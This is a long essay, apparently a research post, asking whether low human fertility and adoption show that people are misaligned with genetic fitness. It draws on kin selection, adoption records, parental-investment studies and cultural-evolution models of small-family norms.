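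Bolund notes that results conflict between populations, and that in some the trade-off is strong. *Life-history theory, fertility and reproductive success in humans* (Strassmann and Gillespie, 2002) reports the clearest case, among the Dogon, farmers in Mali. Dogon women lost more than half of their children, and the expected number of survivors peaked at 4.1 per woman, at 10.5 births. About 83% of the women had between 7 and 13 births, a range in which the expected number of survivors was statistically indistinguishable from the peak.

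*When fecundity does not equal fitness* examined three generations of Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, using registers that the clergy were legally required to keep. Among landless families, each additional birth added less to a woman's long-term fitness than the one before, because fewer of her children survived to adulthood. Landowning families did not show the same diminishing returns. So the theory behind the small-family defence is sound, and it applies best where food is short and many children die. Rich countries today are closer to the Finnish landowners than to the landless families, and even the Dogon did best with a family several times larger than the modern average.

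There is less evidence from rich countries than the confident conclusions suggest. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* says that evolutionary researchers long assumed people in these countries did not maximize fitness, which may be one reason researchers studied them so little. Many early papers on whether low fertility could be adaptive were purely theoretical. The direct tests in New Mexico and Sweden nevertheless agree, and *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* lists several evolutionary theories, including Kaplan's, that treat low fertility as not adaptive.

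### Could nieces and nephews make up the difference?

Suppose a group of women have 1.5 children on average but could have raised 4. By Hamilton's rule, a woman makes up for the missing 2.5 children by helping relatives if rb = 2.5, where r is her relatedness to them and b is the number of extra children they have because of her help. For full siblings r is 1/2, so her brothers and sisters must have five more children in total than they would have had without her help.

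| Relative who receives the help | Relatedness to the helper | Extra children needed to offset 2.5 of one's own |
|---|---|---|
| Full sibling | 1/2 | 5 |
| Half-sibling | 1/4 | 10 |
| First cousin | 1/8 | 20 |

If she has one brother, who would also have had 1.5 children without her help, she must raise that to 6.5. If she has two siblings, she must raise their average to 4. Families that large would be easy to see in national statistics, but siblings belong to the same low-fertility populations as everyone else, and Italy, for example, is not split evenly between people with no children and people with seven.

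People in small families also have fewer siblings to help. If half of the women in a country had one child and half had two, for an average of 1.5, one child in three would have no siblings and the others would have one each. An only child could help cousins instead, but would have to cause 20 extra births among them.

An individual with few children can still make up the difference by helping a sister have a much larger family. But such help can't raise the population's average inclusive fitness above its average number of children. Nieces are counted as their own mothers' children, so the total fertility rate already includes any births that result from help between siblings. Wild and West's baseline includes average help, so the additions and deductions for help cancel out across the population. If the average woman has 1.5 children, average inclusive fitness is also equivalent to 1.5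 children.

A defender could reply that fertility would be even lower without help from relatives. That may well be true, and it would mean the helpers spread their genes more successfully than their own family size suggests. But the correction for kin only changes who gets credit for the births that happen, so it doesn't bring the population any closer to the four children that were feasible.

### Has family size always varied with circumstances?

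In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Kaj Sotala argues that humans have not recently become misaligned with evolution. Yudkowsky attributes such a change to a burst of new technology that included contraception, but people limited their families long before that. Sotala takes several examples from a book on the anthropology of childhood. The Ache, foragers in Paraguay, killed about a fifth of their children. The Tapirapé of central Brazil allowed three children per family. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of the 141 births in one study (38%) ended in infanticide, often because the mother was not yet in a stable relationship.

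Sotala argues that selection gave humans many desires and a flexible way of weighing them against one another. Foragers have fewer children because children are a burden when a group is always on the move, while farmers have more because children can work. Following the economist Robin Hanson, Sotala suggests that modern people may be returning to forager habits as they grow richer. On this view, people are still responding to their circumstances as they always have.

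Farmers have modestly higher fertility than foragers. An influential comparison by Campbell and Wood found no significant difference in average fertility among foragers, horticulturalists (who garden on a small scale) and agriculturalists. In response, Bentley, Jasienska and Goldberg (1993) did their own analysis and found a significant difference. Farmers averaged about 6.6 births per woman, foragers 5.6 and horticulturalists 5.4. Fertility also varies a lot within each group. Among foragers, !Kung women of the Kalahari averaged about 4.7 births, while Ache women averaged about 8, even though the Ache often practised infanticide.

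Sotala is right that foraging societies had fewer births per woman than farming societies, but the difference was only about one birth. The average American woman has four fewer births than the average forager, so a return to forager habits can't explain much of the modern decline.

The comparison supports Sotala more if we count only children who survived to adulthood. The human population hardly grew for most of prehistory, so the average woman had only slightly more than two such children. Nearly every child in a rich country now survives, so the United States, at 1.6 children per woman, is somewhat below the ancestral average, and only countries like South Korea are far below it. However, early death limited the size of our ancestors' families, while modern parents could raise four children and mostly choose not to. Modern family size is therefore far below what is now possible.

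In the past, limiting births could also increase the number of surviving children. A !Kung mother carried her youngest child on long foraging trips, and births were typically about four years apart. *Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment* notes that mothers carried children for longer where there were more predators, which delayed the next pregnancy. The anthropologist Nicholas Blurton Jones calculated in the 1980s that intervals of about four years left a woman with the most surviving children, although later researchers disputed how well the pattern holds. As a hypothetical example, if ten closely spaced children each have a 30% chance of surviving, three survive on average, but if five widely spaced children each have a 70% chance, 3.5 survive. Even infanticide could increase the number of survivors if it saved an older child whom the mother could not otherwise have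 fed.

So the same tendency to have fewer children when children take a lot of resources to raise may have raised fitness in the Kalahari and lowered it in Uppsala. This supports Sotala's claim that human motives have not changed much. A critic in the comments accepts that claim but draws the opposite conclusion from it, arguing that the old drives persist while their effects on reproduction have changed, perhaps drastically. The critic also bets that even foragers have enough children to replace themselves.

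Sotala answers that falling birth rates seem less important than the fact that most people still want children, and that the decline is recent and may not last. The evidence for the first point is a 2022 poll in which 22% of respondents neither had nor wanted children, so the other 78% had or wanted them. This is good evidence against the idea that people want only sex and have lost interest in babies. But the 78% includes couples who stop at one child, so the poll doesn't show how many children people want.

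Sotala's objection to the usual story about contraception is stronger. France's birth rate began to fall in the late eighteenth century, long before the pill. Modern contraception made it easier to have a small family, but people could limit births much earlier, and sometimes wanted to. Humans are therefore a less clear example of one invention suddenly breaking the link between sex and reproduction than Yudkowsky suggests.

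### Sperm and egg donation

Raising another child takes years of work, so parents who stop at two may do so because they are exhausted. Sperm donation removes nearly all of that work because other people raise the children. The donor is related by 1/2 to each child, just as he would be to a child he raised. Under the British limit of ten families per donor, a man could have more genetic children than almost any ordinary father.

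Some sperm donors have far exceeded such limits. In 2023 a court in The Hague ordered a Dutch donor, Jonathan Meijer, to stop donating after finding that he had fathered at least 550 children. He had misled parents about the number. He is apparently the donor whom dynomight credits with about 1,000 children. In 2025 an investigation by European public broadcasters found that clinics in 14 countries had conceived at least 197 children with sperm from another man, who donated to a Danish bank. He unknowingly carried a gene variant that greatly raises the risk of cancer, and he passed it on to some of the children.

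Few men apply to donate sperm. Allan Pacey and colleagues (2023) followed 11,712 men who applied to Cryos, a large sperm bank, in Denmark and the United States in 2018 and 2019. Those countries have roughly 60 million men between 18 and 45, or about 5,000 for every applicant. Cryos recruits in only a few cities, so this ratio understates men's interest. But even if other banks together received twenty times as many applications, fewer than one man in 200 would have applied.

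Fewer than 4% of the applicants ended up as donors. Many failed tests of their health or sperm quality, and over half withdrew. A man who wanted many descendants might therefore be rejected by every clinic, even though donating itself is easy. Demand for donated sperm is also limited, so if every man applied, the average man would gain almost no descendants.

Payments for sperm donation are better evidence of how much men want genetic children than the number of donor places. Clinics pay donors or compensate them for their time. If men wanted genetic children as much as they want money or status, they would compete for those few places and pay the clinics to take their sperm. Rich men could buy access to hundreds of descendants for less than the price of a yacht, but there is no large market for this.

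Egg donation is a weaker example because it is harder on the donor. She injects hormones for about two weeks, and a doctor then collects the eggs with a needle while she is sedated. US professional guidelines suggest a maximum of six rounds in a lifetime. Even so, a few rounds could give a woman several genetic children without her becoming pregnant, and American clinics pay donors thousands of dollars per round to persuade them to donate.

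### What births reveal about motives

A birth register would have identical entries for three women who each had one child, even if their goals differed. Suppose the first wanted only one child. The second wanted four but could not find a partner until she was 41. The third wanted as many descendants as possible and wrongly believed that putting all her money into one child would achieve this. All three had fewer children than was in some sense feasible, but only the third was aiming for anything close to fitness.

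Having many descendants is equally ambiguous evidence about motive. Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, said in 2024 that he had more than 100 biological children through sperm donation. By his account, he started because a friend could not have children, and continued because a clinic told him that good donors were scarce. A man who wanted only to spread his genes could have done the same. Most people who decline to donate give up many possible genetic children to avoid a small inconvenience or awkward contact from a child 18 years later. Declining to donate is better evidence about motive than having a small family, because money and exhaustion do so little to explain it.

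The United Nations Population Fund's *The Real Fertility Crisis* (2025) polled people in 14 countries and found that about a fifth of adults of childbearing age did not expect to have as many children as they wanted. Many cited money as a reason. Some of the decline in births therefore comes from people having fewer children than they want. But surveys in rich countries usually find that people's ideal family has about two children. Even if everyone had their ideal number, the typical couple would still have only two of the four children they could have raised.

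## Adoption and help to relatives in field records and experiments

Most parents raise their own genetic children, so it is hard to tell from ordinary parenting whether people want to pass on their genes or just want to raise a child. Adoption can separate these motives, and some of the best records of it come from Pacific islands. Anthropologists have argued over whether adoption there refutes kin selection altogether.

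### Adoption in the Pacific

Eisenberg reports in *The Adoption Paradox* that adoptees made up 27% of the population of Bellona in the Solomon Islands and 52% on Kapingamarangi in the Carolines, compared with an estimated 4% of Americans. The anthropologist Marshall Sahlins cited customs like these as evidence against kin selection in *The Use and Abuse of Biology* (1976). He argued that if people favoured others according to relatedness (r), children should grow up with their closest genetic kin, and in much of Oceania many did not. People's idea of who counts as a relative did not follow r either. Where descent runs through men, a man's brother's son belongs to his clan, but his sister's son is an outsider and perhaps an enemy, although r is 1/4 for both. Sahlins added that many peoples have no words for fractions and so could not work out r.

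That last point is the weakest. Richard Dawkins replied that a snail grows its shell in a logarithmic spiral without calculating logarithms. Selection can fit behaviour to a quantity that nobody calculates, and cues such as a shared childhood could lead people to help their relatives.

In *Adoption and Kinship in Oceania* (1980), Joan Silk answered the main argument by checking ethnographers' reports to see who had adopted whom. She found that adopters and adoptees were more closely related than would be expected by chance, and later found the same in the Arctic and West Africa. Segal, Li and colleagues (2015) report in *Do parents favor their adoptive or biological children?* that Silk also found that families with both adopted and genetic children favoured the genetic ones when dividing their land.

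The details from a single island are less clear-cut. *Demography and Kinship as Variables of Adoption in the Carolines* (Damas, 1983) collected 223 adoptions from about 150 years of genealogies on Pingelap, an atoll with several hundred inhabitants.

| Adoptive parent | Cases | Usual relatedness to the child |
|---|---|---|
| Aunt or uncle | 81 | 1/4 |
| Grandparent | 40 | 1/4 |
| Brother or sister | 11 | 1/2 |
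| More distant kin | 27 | 1/8 or less |
| Stepfather or other relative by marriage | 8 | 0 |
| Father of an illegitimate child | 1 | 1/2 |
| No known tie | 55 | Unknown |

Damas counts a kinship tie between adopter and child in 75% of adoptions on Pingelap, which is at the low end for the Pacific. On two other islands in the Carolines, the figures were 91% (Romonum) and 97% (Namoluk). But kin can be relatives by marriage, who share no more genes with the child than strangers do, or distant cousins, who share few. About 60% of the Pingelap adopters were close genetic kin.

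People on Pingelap adopted mostly because they had no children, or had no son or no daughter, and kinship mainly affected whom they could ask. Nearly half of the adopting couples never had children. Among women born between 1870 and 1894, when venereal disease was probably spreading, a quarter were childless, and other families adopted 17.6% of the children born to that generation. Among women born between 1920 and 1944, half as many were childless and the adoption rate was 5.4%.

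Damas disputes Silk's suggestion that adoption moves children from large families to small ones. On Pingelap, 37% of the families that gave up a child had no child left at home, and another 30% had only one. The families usually gave away a piece of land as well. When Damas asked why they agreed, people told him that the other couple had no children, or that it was hard to refuse a sister.

These parents lost little genetically, because a child who grows up healthy in an uncle's house passes on their genes just as well as one who grows up at home. A parent who wanted only fitness would hardly mind the move, and might welcome the free time. Damas's informants evidently felt it as a loss, which suggests that they wanted the child's company as well as its survival.

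In *Kin selection and culture*, Hawkes (1983) answered Sahlins with records of garden work in Binumarien, a small community in Highland New Guinea. She compared the pattern of help with both social kinship and genetic connection. She accepted that people classify one another by cultural rules, but argued that kin selection can still explain a good deal about how they organize their lives.

Customs of this kind continue in Vanuatu, where 48 of 282 children in villages in 2019 lived with neither parent, usually because the parents had separated or gone away to work. Relatives were looking after 42 of the 48. Most of these arrangements were informal, and three of the nine formally adopted children lived with people unrelated to them. About 40% of the children living away from their parents rarely or never did their home reading with an adult, compared with 15% of children who lived with both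 parents. Some of that gap may be because the women who took children in had less schooling themselves.

The Pacific evidence refutes the claim that adoption ignores genetic kinship. It can't show that adopters wanted to help their genes, because on a small atoll most of the people someone could ask for a child are relatives of some kind. It also can't establish the outcome of adoption, because a genealogy doesn't show whether the child would otherwise have died or whether the mother went on to have more children.

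### Adoption in the United States

In rich countries, a much larger share of adopters take in genetically unrelated children. No single office counts every American adoption, and the totals are old. An anthropology textbook from Pearson gives more than 100,000 legal adoptions a year in the 1990s, about half of them by relatives. In court records for 1992, relatives and step-parents together account for 42% of adoptions. Such combined counts hide how many adopters are genetic relatives, because a stepfather is as unrelated to the child as a stranger is. Segal and colleagues put the share of recently adopted children with no genetic tie to their adopters at 59%.

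The most regular American adoption figures cover children adopted from foster care. Around 2020, relatives adopted roughly a third of these children. Foster parents, who are mostly strangers when a child arrives, adopted about half, and step-parents adopted almost none.

So kin selection might account for about two in five adoptions. The rest need another explanation, and how the parents treat the child afterwards matters a lot there, because parents who took in a stranger's child but kept most of their money and attention for their genetic children would still be guided partly by relatedness.

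### What parents invest in adopted children

In *Adoptive Parents, Adaptive Parents*, the sociologists Hamilton, Cheng and Powell (2007) compared types of family in a US national survey of about 13,000 households with young schoolchildren, 161 of which had two adoptive parents. (This is Laura Hamilton, not the biologist behind Hamilton's rule.) The adoptive parents invested more than parents in any other type of family, including those with two genetic parents. After the sociologists adjusted for income and education, which explained much of the difference, adoptive parents invested about as much as genetic parents, though they still did more of some things, such as playing games and building things with the child.

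Hamilton and colleagues suggest that adoptive parents compensate because they know they lack the biological tie and that other people may look down on their family. But agencies screen adopters, and nobody adopts by accident, so adoptive parents are probably keener on parenthood than average. That may be a simpler explanation, and a comparison between families can't separate it from compensation.

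Kyle Gibson tried to avoid this problem in 2009 by comparing children within the same family. He surveyed American parents who had at least one genetic and one adopted child over the age of 22. According to his abstract, which Pontikos reprints in *parental investment on adopted children* (2009), parents invested more in the adopted child, especially in education and personal help. *Adoption and parental investment* (2009) quotes his finding that every significant difference favoured adoptees, who were more likely to get preschool, private tutoring, summer school, cars, rent and loans.

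However, the adoptees had also left school earlier, and more of them had been arrested, divorced or treated for addiction. Gibson concluded that "the squeaky wheel gets the grease" and that parents were responding to need, not favouring the adopted child. Pontikos suggests the extra need may have come from bad experiences before the adoption, genes inherited from troubled birth parents, or a poor match of temperament between child and adopters. The sample was also small. According to a reader's comment on *Adoption and parental investment*, 126 of 300 families returned the survey.

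Larger American datasets contain some evidence that parents favor their biological children. In time diaries kept between 2007 and 2018, parents with both adopted and biological children spent less time each day with the adopted ones, including less time alone with them. Census data on nearly 35,000 children show that 90% were in families that sent either all or none of the siblings to private school. In the other families, the adopted child was less likely to attend. These results don't strictly contradict Gibson's, since he also counted help that parents gave to adult children in trouble.

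Segal and colleagues studied how parents see "virtual twins", unrelated children of nearly the same age who have grown up in one home since infancy. In 41 of the 135 pairs, one child was adopted and the other was the parents' biological child. These parents reported equally many good traits in both children but more bad traits in the adopted one. This might be a bias towards kin, or it might be accurate, because adopted children do tend to have more behavioural problems. We can't tell which from the parents' ratings alone.

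Stepchildren and adopted strangers fare differently even though r is 0 for both, so relatedness alone does not govern care. Segal and colleagues cite research by Martin Daly and Margo Wilson finding that stepchildren were 40 times as likely to suffer physical abuse as children living with their genetic parents. Killings of stepchildren are very rare, and Daly and Perry (2022), in *Sexual Selection and the Treatment of Predecessors’ Progeny by Replacement Mates*, deny that they are an adaptation. They describe the average step-parent as investing less than a birth parent "but more than nothing", and discuss the view that a step-parent's care is partly courtship of the child's mother or father. Adoptive parents set out to get a child, whereas step-parents set out to get a partner. Since relatedness is the same in both cases, this difference in what they wanted seems to matter more.

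Historical Taiwan is an exception to both patterns. Families there adopted some girls as future brides for their sons, in what are called minor marriages, and others for different reasons. Mattison, Seabright and colleagues (2018), in *Adopted daughters and adopted daughters-in-law in Taiwan*, found that both groups had lower mortality than biological daughters. The advantage was larger for the girls not adopted as brides, even though the brides would bear the family's grandchildren. A likely reason for the poor survival of biological daughters is that they competed with brothers whom their parents strongly preferred. Unlike surveys of tutoring and playtime, this is evidence about outcome, since deaths affect fitness directly. It shows that a custom can outweigh relatedness even in its effect on survival.

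### The fitness cost of three adoptions

Whether an adoption lowers a person's inclusive fitness depends on what would have happened without it. The following three cases use invented numbers.

A grandmother can increase her inclusive fitness by adopting her unmarried daughter's child. This was nearly the only kind of adoption left on Pingelap by 1978, when maternal grandparents had adopted eight of the atoll's 11 adoptees. Seven of the 11 were illegitimate, and having such a child made it harder for the mother to marry. The grandmother is past childbearing, so she gives up no births by adopting. The grandchild's existence doesn't count as part of her gain, but the effects of her care do. Suppose her care raises the child's chance of surviving to adulthood from 60% to 90%, and her daughter then marries and has one more surviving child than she otherwise would have. The daughter gains 1.3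 surviving children. If the grandmother's other children lose 0.2 because she has less time for them, the net gain is 1.1 grandchildren. Each grandchild counts for half as much as a child of her own, so this equals 0.55 of a child.

The second case is an infertile couple who adopt a stranger's baby. Eisenberg points out that this may be a mistake in terms of fitness, even though they could not have had children of their own, because they could have spent the same money and time on close relatives. If the wife would otherwise have helped her sister to raise one more child, adopting reduces her inclusive fitness by the equivalent of half a child of her own. Adopting does not reduce the couple's fitness if they would otherwise have spent the money on holidays.

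In the third case, a fertile couple adopt a stranger's baby instead of having one of their own. Each partner has one fewer biological child, with no gain in inclusive fitness to offset the loss.

| Adoption | Own children forgone | Change in relatives' children | Effect on inclusive fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmother adopts her daughter's child | 0 | +1.1 | +0.55 |
| Infertile couple adopt a stranger | 0 | 0 or −1 | 0 or −0.5 |
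| Fertile couple adopt a stranger instead of having a child | 1 | 0 | −1 |

If we counted only people's own children, the first two cases would both score zero. Counting kin raises the grandmother's score and may lower the infertile couple's. So the correct criterion counts adoption within the family as a gain in fitness, but it may count adopting strangers as a loss that the popular criterion would miss.

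Dawkins, as quoted by Eisenberg, calls adoption a "double whammy" because the adopter both fails to reproduce and helps a rival to do so. But helping a stranger's child does the adopter almost no genetic harm, since it leaves the expected shares of gene variants unchanged. The loss comes from the child the adopter did not have or the help that relatives did not get.

Most adoptive couples have fertility problems, so the second case is much more common than the third. These couples have few ways left to increase their fitness, so adoption is poor evidence that people are badly misaligned in outcome. It is better evidence about motive, because a couple who cared only about inclusive fitness would have no reason to want a stranger's baby.

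Still, many infertile couples try hard to have a genetic child first. Eisenberg, whose wife had lost her ovaries and uterus to cancer, was baffled by friends who went through repeated rounds of fertility treatment before considering adoption. Such couples evidently want something that adoption doesn't provide, but it need not be a genetic tie, because some of them want a pregnancy or a newborn. Couples who use donated embryos go through pregnancy and birth with a child related to neither of them. Segal and colleagues cite a study that found no difference in the quality of parenting between 21 such families and families whose children came from the parents' own eggs and sperm.

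### Enduring pain for relatives

A weakness of generosity surveys is that people can say they would help without having to do it. In *Kinship and Altruism*, Madsen and colleagues (2007) instead tested how long people would endure pain to benefit a recipient. Participants held a posture that skiers use in training, with their backs against a wall and their thighs level, as if sitting on a chair, which soon becomes painful. The longer they held it, the more a chosen recipient received. Across trials, the recipient might be the participant, a parent or sibling, a grandparent, aunt or nephew, a cousin, or an unrelated friend.

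Participants in Britain tended to hold out longer for closer relatives, and Zulu participants in South Africa showed the same broad pattern. Hamilton's rule would predict this if people applied it second by second. Each extra second earns the recipient a fixed amount, k, but hurts more than the second before. A person who weights the recipient's gain by relatedness, r, should stop when the pain of the next second exceeds rk. If pain rises steadily at a rate a, the stopping time is rk/a, and people should hold out twice as long for a sister as for a niece.

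The experiment supports the ordering but not these exact ratios, because nobody knows how fast the pain rises for a given person or how many extra births a few pounds would lead to. Neither the pain nor the money is likely to affect how many children anybody has, so the experiment is evidence only about motive. It is good evidence that people care more about closer kin, but participants usually also grew up with their closer kin, and a sister may well share her winnings. Someone who wanted inclusive fitness for its own sake would also have asked, for example, whether the aunt was still young enough to have children, which the participants had no need to ask.

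### Wills and gifts

Wills involve much larger sums. *Inheritance of Wealth as Human Kin Investment* (Smith, Kish and Crawford, 1987) examined the wills of 1,000 people who died in British Columbia. On average, 37% of the estate went to the spouse, 39% to children, 8% to siblings, 8% to grandchildren, nieces and nephews, and less than 1% to cousins. Unrelated people other than the spouse got about 8%.

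Most of this follows relatedness. Children received nearly five times as much as full siblings, who have the same r, but this difference also supports the theory. Siblings of the dead are mostly too old for money to help them have children, whereas sons and daughters may still have families to raise. Spouses are unrelated, but they often pass the money on to the couple's children. However, law and custom favor much the same division, and someone who simply loved their children most would write the same will as someone trying to spread their genes.

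Parents usually leave their children equal shares. In *Unequal Bequests*, Francesconi, Pollak and Tabasso (2015) found that about a third of older American parents with wills planned to leave unequal ones. Many had stepchildren, or genetic children with whom they had lost touch. Contact between parent and child reduced or removed the inequality. This is easy to explain by attachment but hard to explain by relatedness, which doesn't change when a parent and child lose touch.

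Bequests also can't show much sacrifice, since the giver has no further use for the money. They probably have little effect on births either, because a woman who dies at 82 may have nieces in their fifties, who are too old to have another baby. Grandchildren receive help from their grandparents at a younger age. *Predictors of Grandparental Investment Decisions in Contemporary Europe* found that a biological tie predicts how much European grandparents invest, independently of other factors. It also notes that kin may be safer partners for exchanging favours, which would produce the same pattern without any special concern for genes.

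The best evidence that help from relatives affects children's survival comes from poorer societies with high child mortality. Segal and colleagues cite a review by Sear and Mace of 45 populations, in which at least one relative other than the parents improved children's chances of survival. The relatives who made a difference were often maternal grandmothers and older siblings. In a rich country nearly every child survives anyway, so an equally devoted grandmother adds far less to her inclusive fitness by helping.

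### Do childless people make up for it?

The case for inclusive fitness began with the example of a childless woman who helps her sister raise a large family. The most determined search for people like her was in Samoa, where Paul Vasey and Doug VanderLaan studied *fa'afafine*, people whom Samoans recognize as male at birth but who live in a social role distinct from those of men and women. *Fa'afafine* are mostly attracted to men and very rarely have children. Vasey and VanderLaan wanted to know whether genes that favour attraction to men could persist because their carriers help relatives.

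From 2007 onwards, they asked several samples how willing people were to babysit nieces and nephews, buy them presents or pay for their schooling and medicine. Fa'afafine reported more willingness than men attracted to women. Fa'afafine also scored higher than childless women and childless men attracted to women, so childlessness does not explain the difference, even if it leaves people more time and money for other people's children. The result gives no support to the idea that childless people in general make up for having no children by helping kin.

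Another of their comparisons, from 2010, separates concern for kin from a liking for children. Most people who are keen to help nieces and nephews are also keen to help unrelated children. This link was weaker among fa'afafine, so their generosity seemed more specific to family.

Samoan women have about four children each. A fa'afafine who forgoes four children would have to cause eight extra births or survivals among full siblings' children to break even, and willingness to babysit does not show an effect that large. Fa'afafine also tend to have many older siblings, so they may have many nieces and nephews who would have existed without any help. Vasey and VanderLaan measured willingness to help, which bears on motive, but not how many children their participants' siblings would have had without them.

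Researchers have not found the same disposition in most of the industrial countries where they looked for it. Bobrow and Bailey (2001), in *Is Male Homosexuality Maintained via Kin Selection?*, found that gay men in the United States were no more generous to relatives than heterosexual men and were somewhat more estranged from them. Rahman and Hull (2005) found no difference in Britain, and Vasey and VanderLaan found none in Japan. Vasey and VanderLaan suggest that the trait appears only where families live close together and accept their gay members, as in Samoa and perhaps in ancestral groups. They may be right, but then the trait would no longer add much to fitness in the countries with the lowest birth rates.

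All these studies concern gay men or fa'afafine, who are a small part of the childless population. *Childlessness Predicts Helping of Nieces and Nephews in United States, 1910* (Pollet and Dunbar, 2008) used a broader sample, from that year's census, and found that childless couples were more likely than parents to have a niece or nephew living with them. Taking in a child is actual help rather than a stated intention to help. But a census can't show whether the child would have fared worse elsewhere, or whether the sibling had another baby as a result. No study of childless helpers has yet found anything near the two extra nieces or nephews needed to replace one child.

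### Kin preference and the urge to care for children

Some of this behaviour can't be explained without relatedness, or cues to it. A general fondness for children would not lead people to endure more pain for a brother than for a cousin, since both may be adults. Nor would it explain why people so rarely favour cousins in their wills, or why Pacific islanders who wanted a child so often adopted a niece or a grandson, although a shortage of unrelated families to ask may partly explain the islanders' choices.

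A general urge to care explains the adoption of strangers much better. In the usual evolutionary account, as Eisenberg describes it, people evolved a strong urge to nurture because it was useful, and early humans so rarely had the chance to care for an unrelated child that selection did little to restrict the urge to relatives. One biologist compares this to the love of salt, which was healthy on the savanna but is less so where salty food is easy to buy. Eisenberg adds a reason why the urge transfers so easily. Many newborns died, and mothers who became attached at once would have lost months to grief, so attachment grows gradually and can form with any baby who stays long enough. His own adopted daughter at first struck him as a "blob", but four days later he and his wife loved her.

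He also has two objections to this account. First, if people will love any baby left with them, early humans should have evolved a habit of leaving babies at strangers' caves, and then a habit of rejecting such babies. Second, an unsatisfied wish for children can't explain why his grandparents, who had already raised their own children, doted on his adopted daughter and boasted about her more than about their genetic great-grandchildren.

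The first objection assumes that a mother who abandoned her baby could expect someone else to raise it. In a small band, the baby would have needed milk from another woman, who would usually have known whose child it was, and the mother could seldom be sure that this woman would agree to nurse it. The second objection is a problem only if the urge to nurture stops once people have had enough children. If the urge responds to whichever child the family treats as its own, it explains the grandparents' affection as well as it explains Eisenberg's.

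Other animals also care for unrelated young. Harbour seals on Sable Island in Canada that lose their own pups in the crowd often adopt others. DNA tests showed that neighbours on the beach were not relatives, which counts against biologists' guess that the adoptions were a form of kin selection. The seals may mistake the pups for their own. Human adopters know that the child is not theirs genetically, and many know enough biology to see that raising the child will not pass on their genes. They could respond to infertility by devoting themselves to their siblings' children, but they usually look for a child to raise.

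## How family size is inherited through genes and culture

Adoptive parents pass on their language, their religion and often their idea of how large a family should be, but none of their genes. A norm can therefore spread without genetic inheritance, even while the people who hold it have fewer children than everyone else. This may explain how family size fell so far below the number of children modern parents could raise.

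### Dual inheritance theory

The mathematical study of this process began with two books: *Cultural Transmission and Evolution* (1981) by Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman, and *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985) by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson. They treat genes and culture as two systems of inheritance that affect each other, an approach called dual inheritance theory. According to Heidi Colleran's review *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, both books used falling birth rates as a standard example of culture leading people away from maximum genetic fitness.

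Children get their genes from their parents but can learn norms from anyone. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman distinguished vertical transmission (from parents), oblique transmission (from teachers and other older people) and horizontal transmission (from peers). If people learned only from their parents, a norm that reduced family size would die out much as a gene variant with the same effect would. But a teacher with no children can pass the norm on to hundreds of pupils.

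Selection probably favoured learning from others because finding everything out for oneself is slow and dangerous. One easy way to learn is to copy people who are successful or respected. Since the learner often can't tell which habits made those people successful, it makes sense to copy several. For most of history this would have tended to raise fitness, because richer people usually had more children. Now it often lowers fitness, because the years people need for a career are the same years in which they could raise a family.

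Boyd and Richerson argued that competition for high positions makes this worse. Most people can become parents, but only one person can run a company, and those who put work before children are more likely to get that job. Many others then see and imitate them, even if they never recommend small families to anyone. Teachers similarly pass on the value of education, and have usually delayed having children to get an education themselves.

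In a model by Ihara and Feldman, parents pass on a preference for education, and more education means more learning from teachers. A small-family norm then spreads faster than it could through parents alone. In a related model by Kendal and colleagues, such a norm can take over even against strong natural selection if people learn a lot from their peers and feel little pressure to conform to the old norm. But as Colleran points out, these models typically assume that high-status people already have fewer children. The models are therefore better at explaining how small families spread than why high-status people first chose them.

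### A model of a small-family norm

Suppose 10% of women hold a small-family norm and have two children each, while the other 90% have three. Children start with their mother's norm, and those who start with the small-family norm keep it. As young adults, those from large-family homes each meet one random person of their own age and, if that person holds the small-family norm, adopt it with probability s = 0.8.

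1. Ten small-family women have 20 children, and 90 large-family women have 270. Births alone reduce the norm's share from 10% to 20/290, or 6.9%.
2. Of the remaining 93.1%, a fraction 0.8 × 0.069 switch, which adds 5.1 percentage points.
3. The norm's share in the new generation is therefore 12.0%.

While the norm is rare, each generation multiplies its share by about (1 + s) × 2/3, so it spreads if s is greater than 1/2. At s = 0.8, a majority hold it by the ninth generation. In the Price equation for this process, the covariance term is negative because holders of the norm have fewer children, but the term for differences between parents and children is positive and larger. For genes, that second term is zero when inheritance is fair, so a gene variant with the same effect on births would disappear.

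Imitation can also be too weak to sustain a norm in this model. Since s can't exceed 1, a rare norm can at most double its share through imitation in each generation. If the rest of the population had six children instead of three, the norm would lose two-thirds of its share through births, and imitation could not make up the loss. For the norm to survive, people would need more than one chance per generation to adopt it, or a way to acquire it that did not depend on how many neighbours already held it.

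Influence over other people's family size also affects inclusive fitness. A woman who persuades her sister to have one fewer child loses the equivalent of half a child of her own. If she persuades a stranger, she loses nothing, because they are unrelated (r = 0). A famous person could therefore halve a country's birth rate while losing almost no inclusive fitness, although each person who copied them would lose descendants.

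In many countries, death rates fell before birth rates did. Wodarz, Stipp and colleagues (2020) offer an explanation in *Evolutionary dynamics of culturally transmitted, fertility-reducing traits*. In their simplest model, fast reproducers have a maximum birth rate of r_f and slow reproducers a lower one, r_s. Everyone dies at rate d, births slow down as the population approaches a fixed limit, and fast reproducers switch to slow reproduction at a net rate set by β. The slow type takes over if

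d < r_s / (1 + (r_f − r_s)/β)

and the fast type wins if d exceeds the same expression with r_f on top. Between the two values, both types persist.

With made-up yearly rates of r_f = 0.10, r_s = 0.08 and β = 0.01, the fast type wins if people live less than 30 years on average, and the slow type wins if they live more than 37.5 years. In a full population, births can only replace deaths. When few people die, there is little room for the fast reproducers' extra children, but people go on imitating one another as before. In simulations by Wodarz and colleagues, fertility fell substantially within one to three generations. Fertility could even fall below replacement if small copying errors could keep changing the preferred family size.

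This result depends on a bias towards imitating slow reproducers. Wodarz and colleagues assume this bias because slow reproducers can put more resources into wealth and status. The result also fails if the population grows exponentially, but it holds if there is a limit on population size that keeps rising. So the model shows that lower mortality *could* have caused slow reproduction to spread, but not that it did.

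### Relatives, villages and television

Relatives have a genetic interest in one another's children that colleagues and classmates lack. *Why Do People Become Modern?* (Newson and Richerson, 2009) bases its kin influence hypothesis on this difference. Under this hypothesis, people talk less to relatives and more to everyone else as a society industrializes, so they hear less encouragement to have children. Norms that favour genetic fitness then weaken over several generations, which could explain why family size keeps changing long after a country has become rich.

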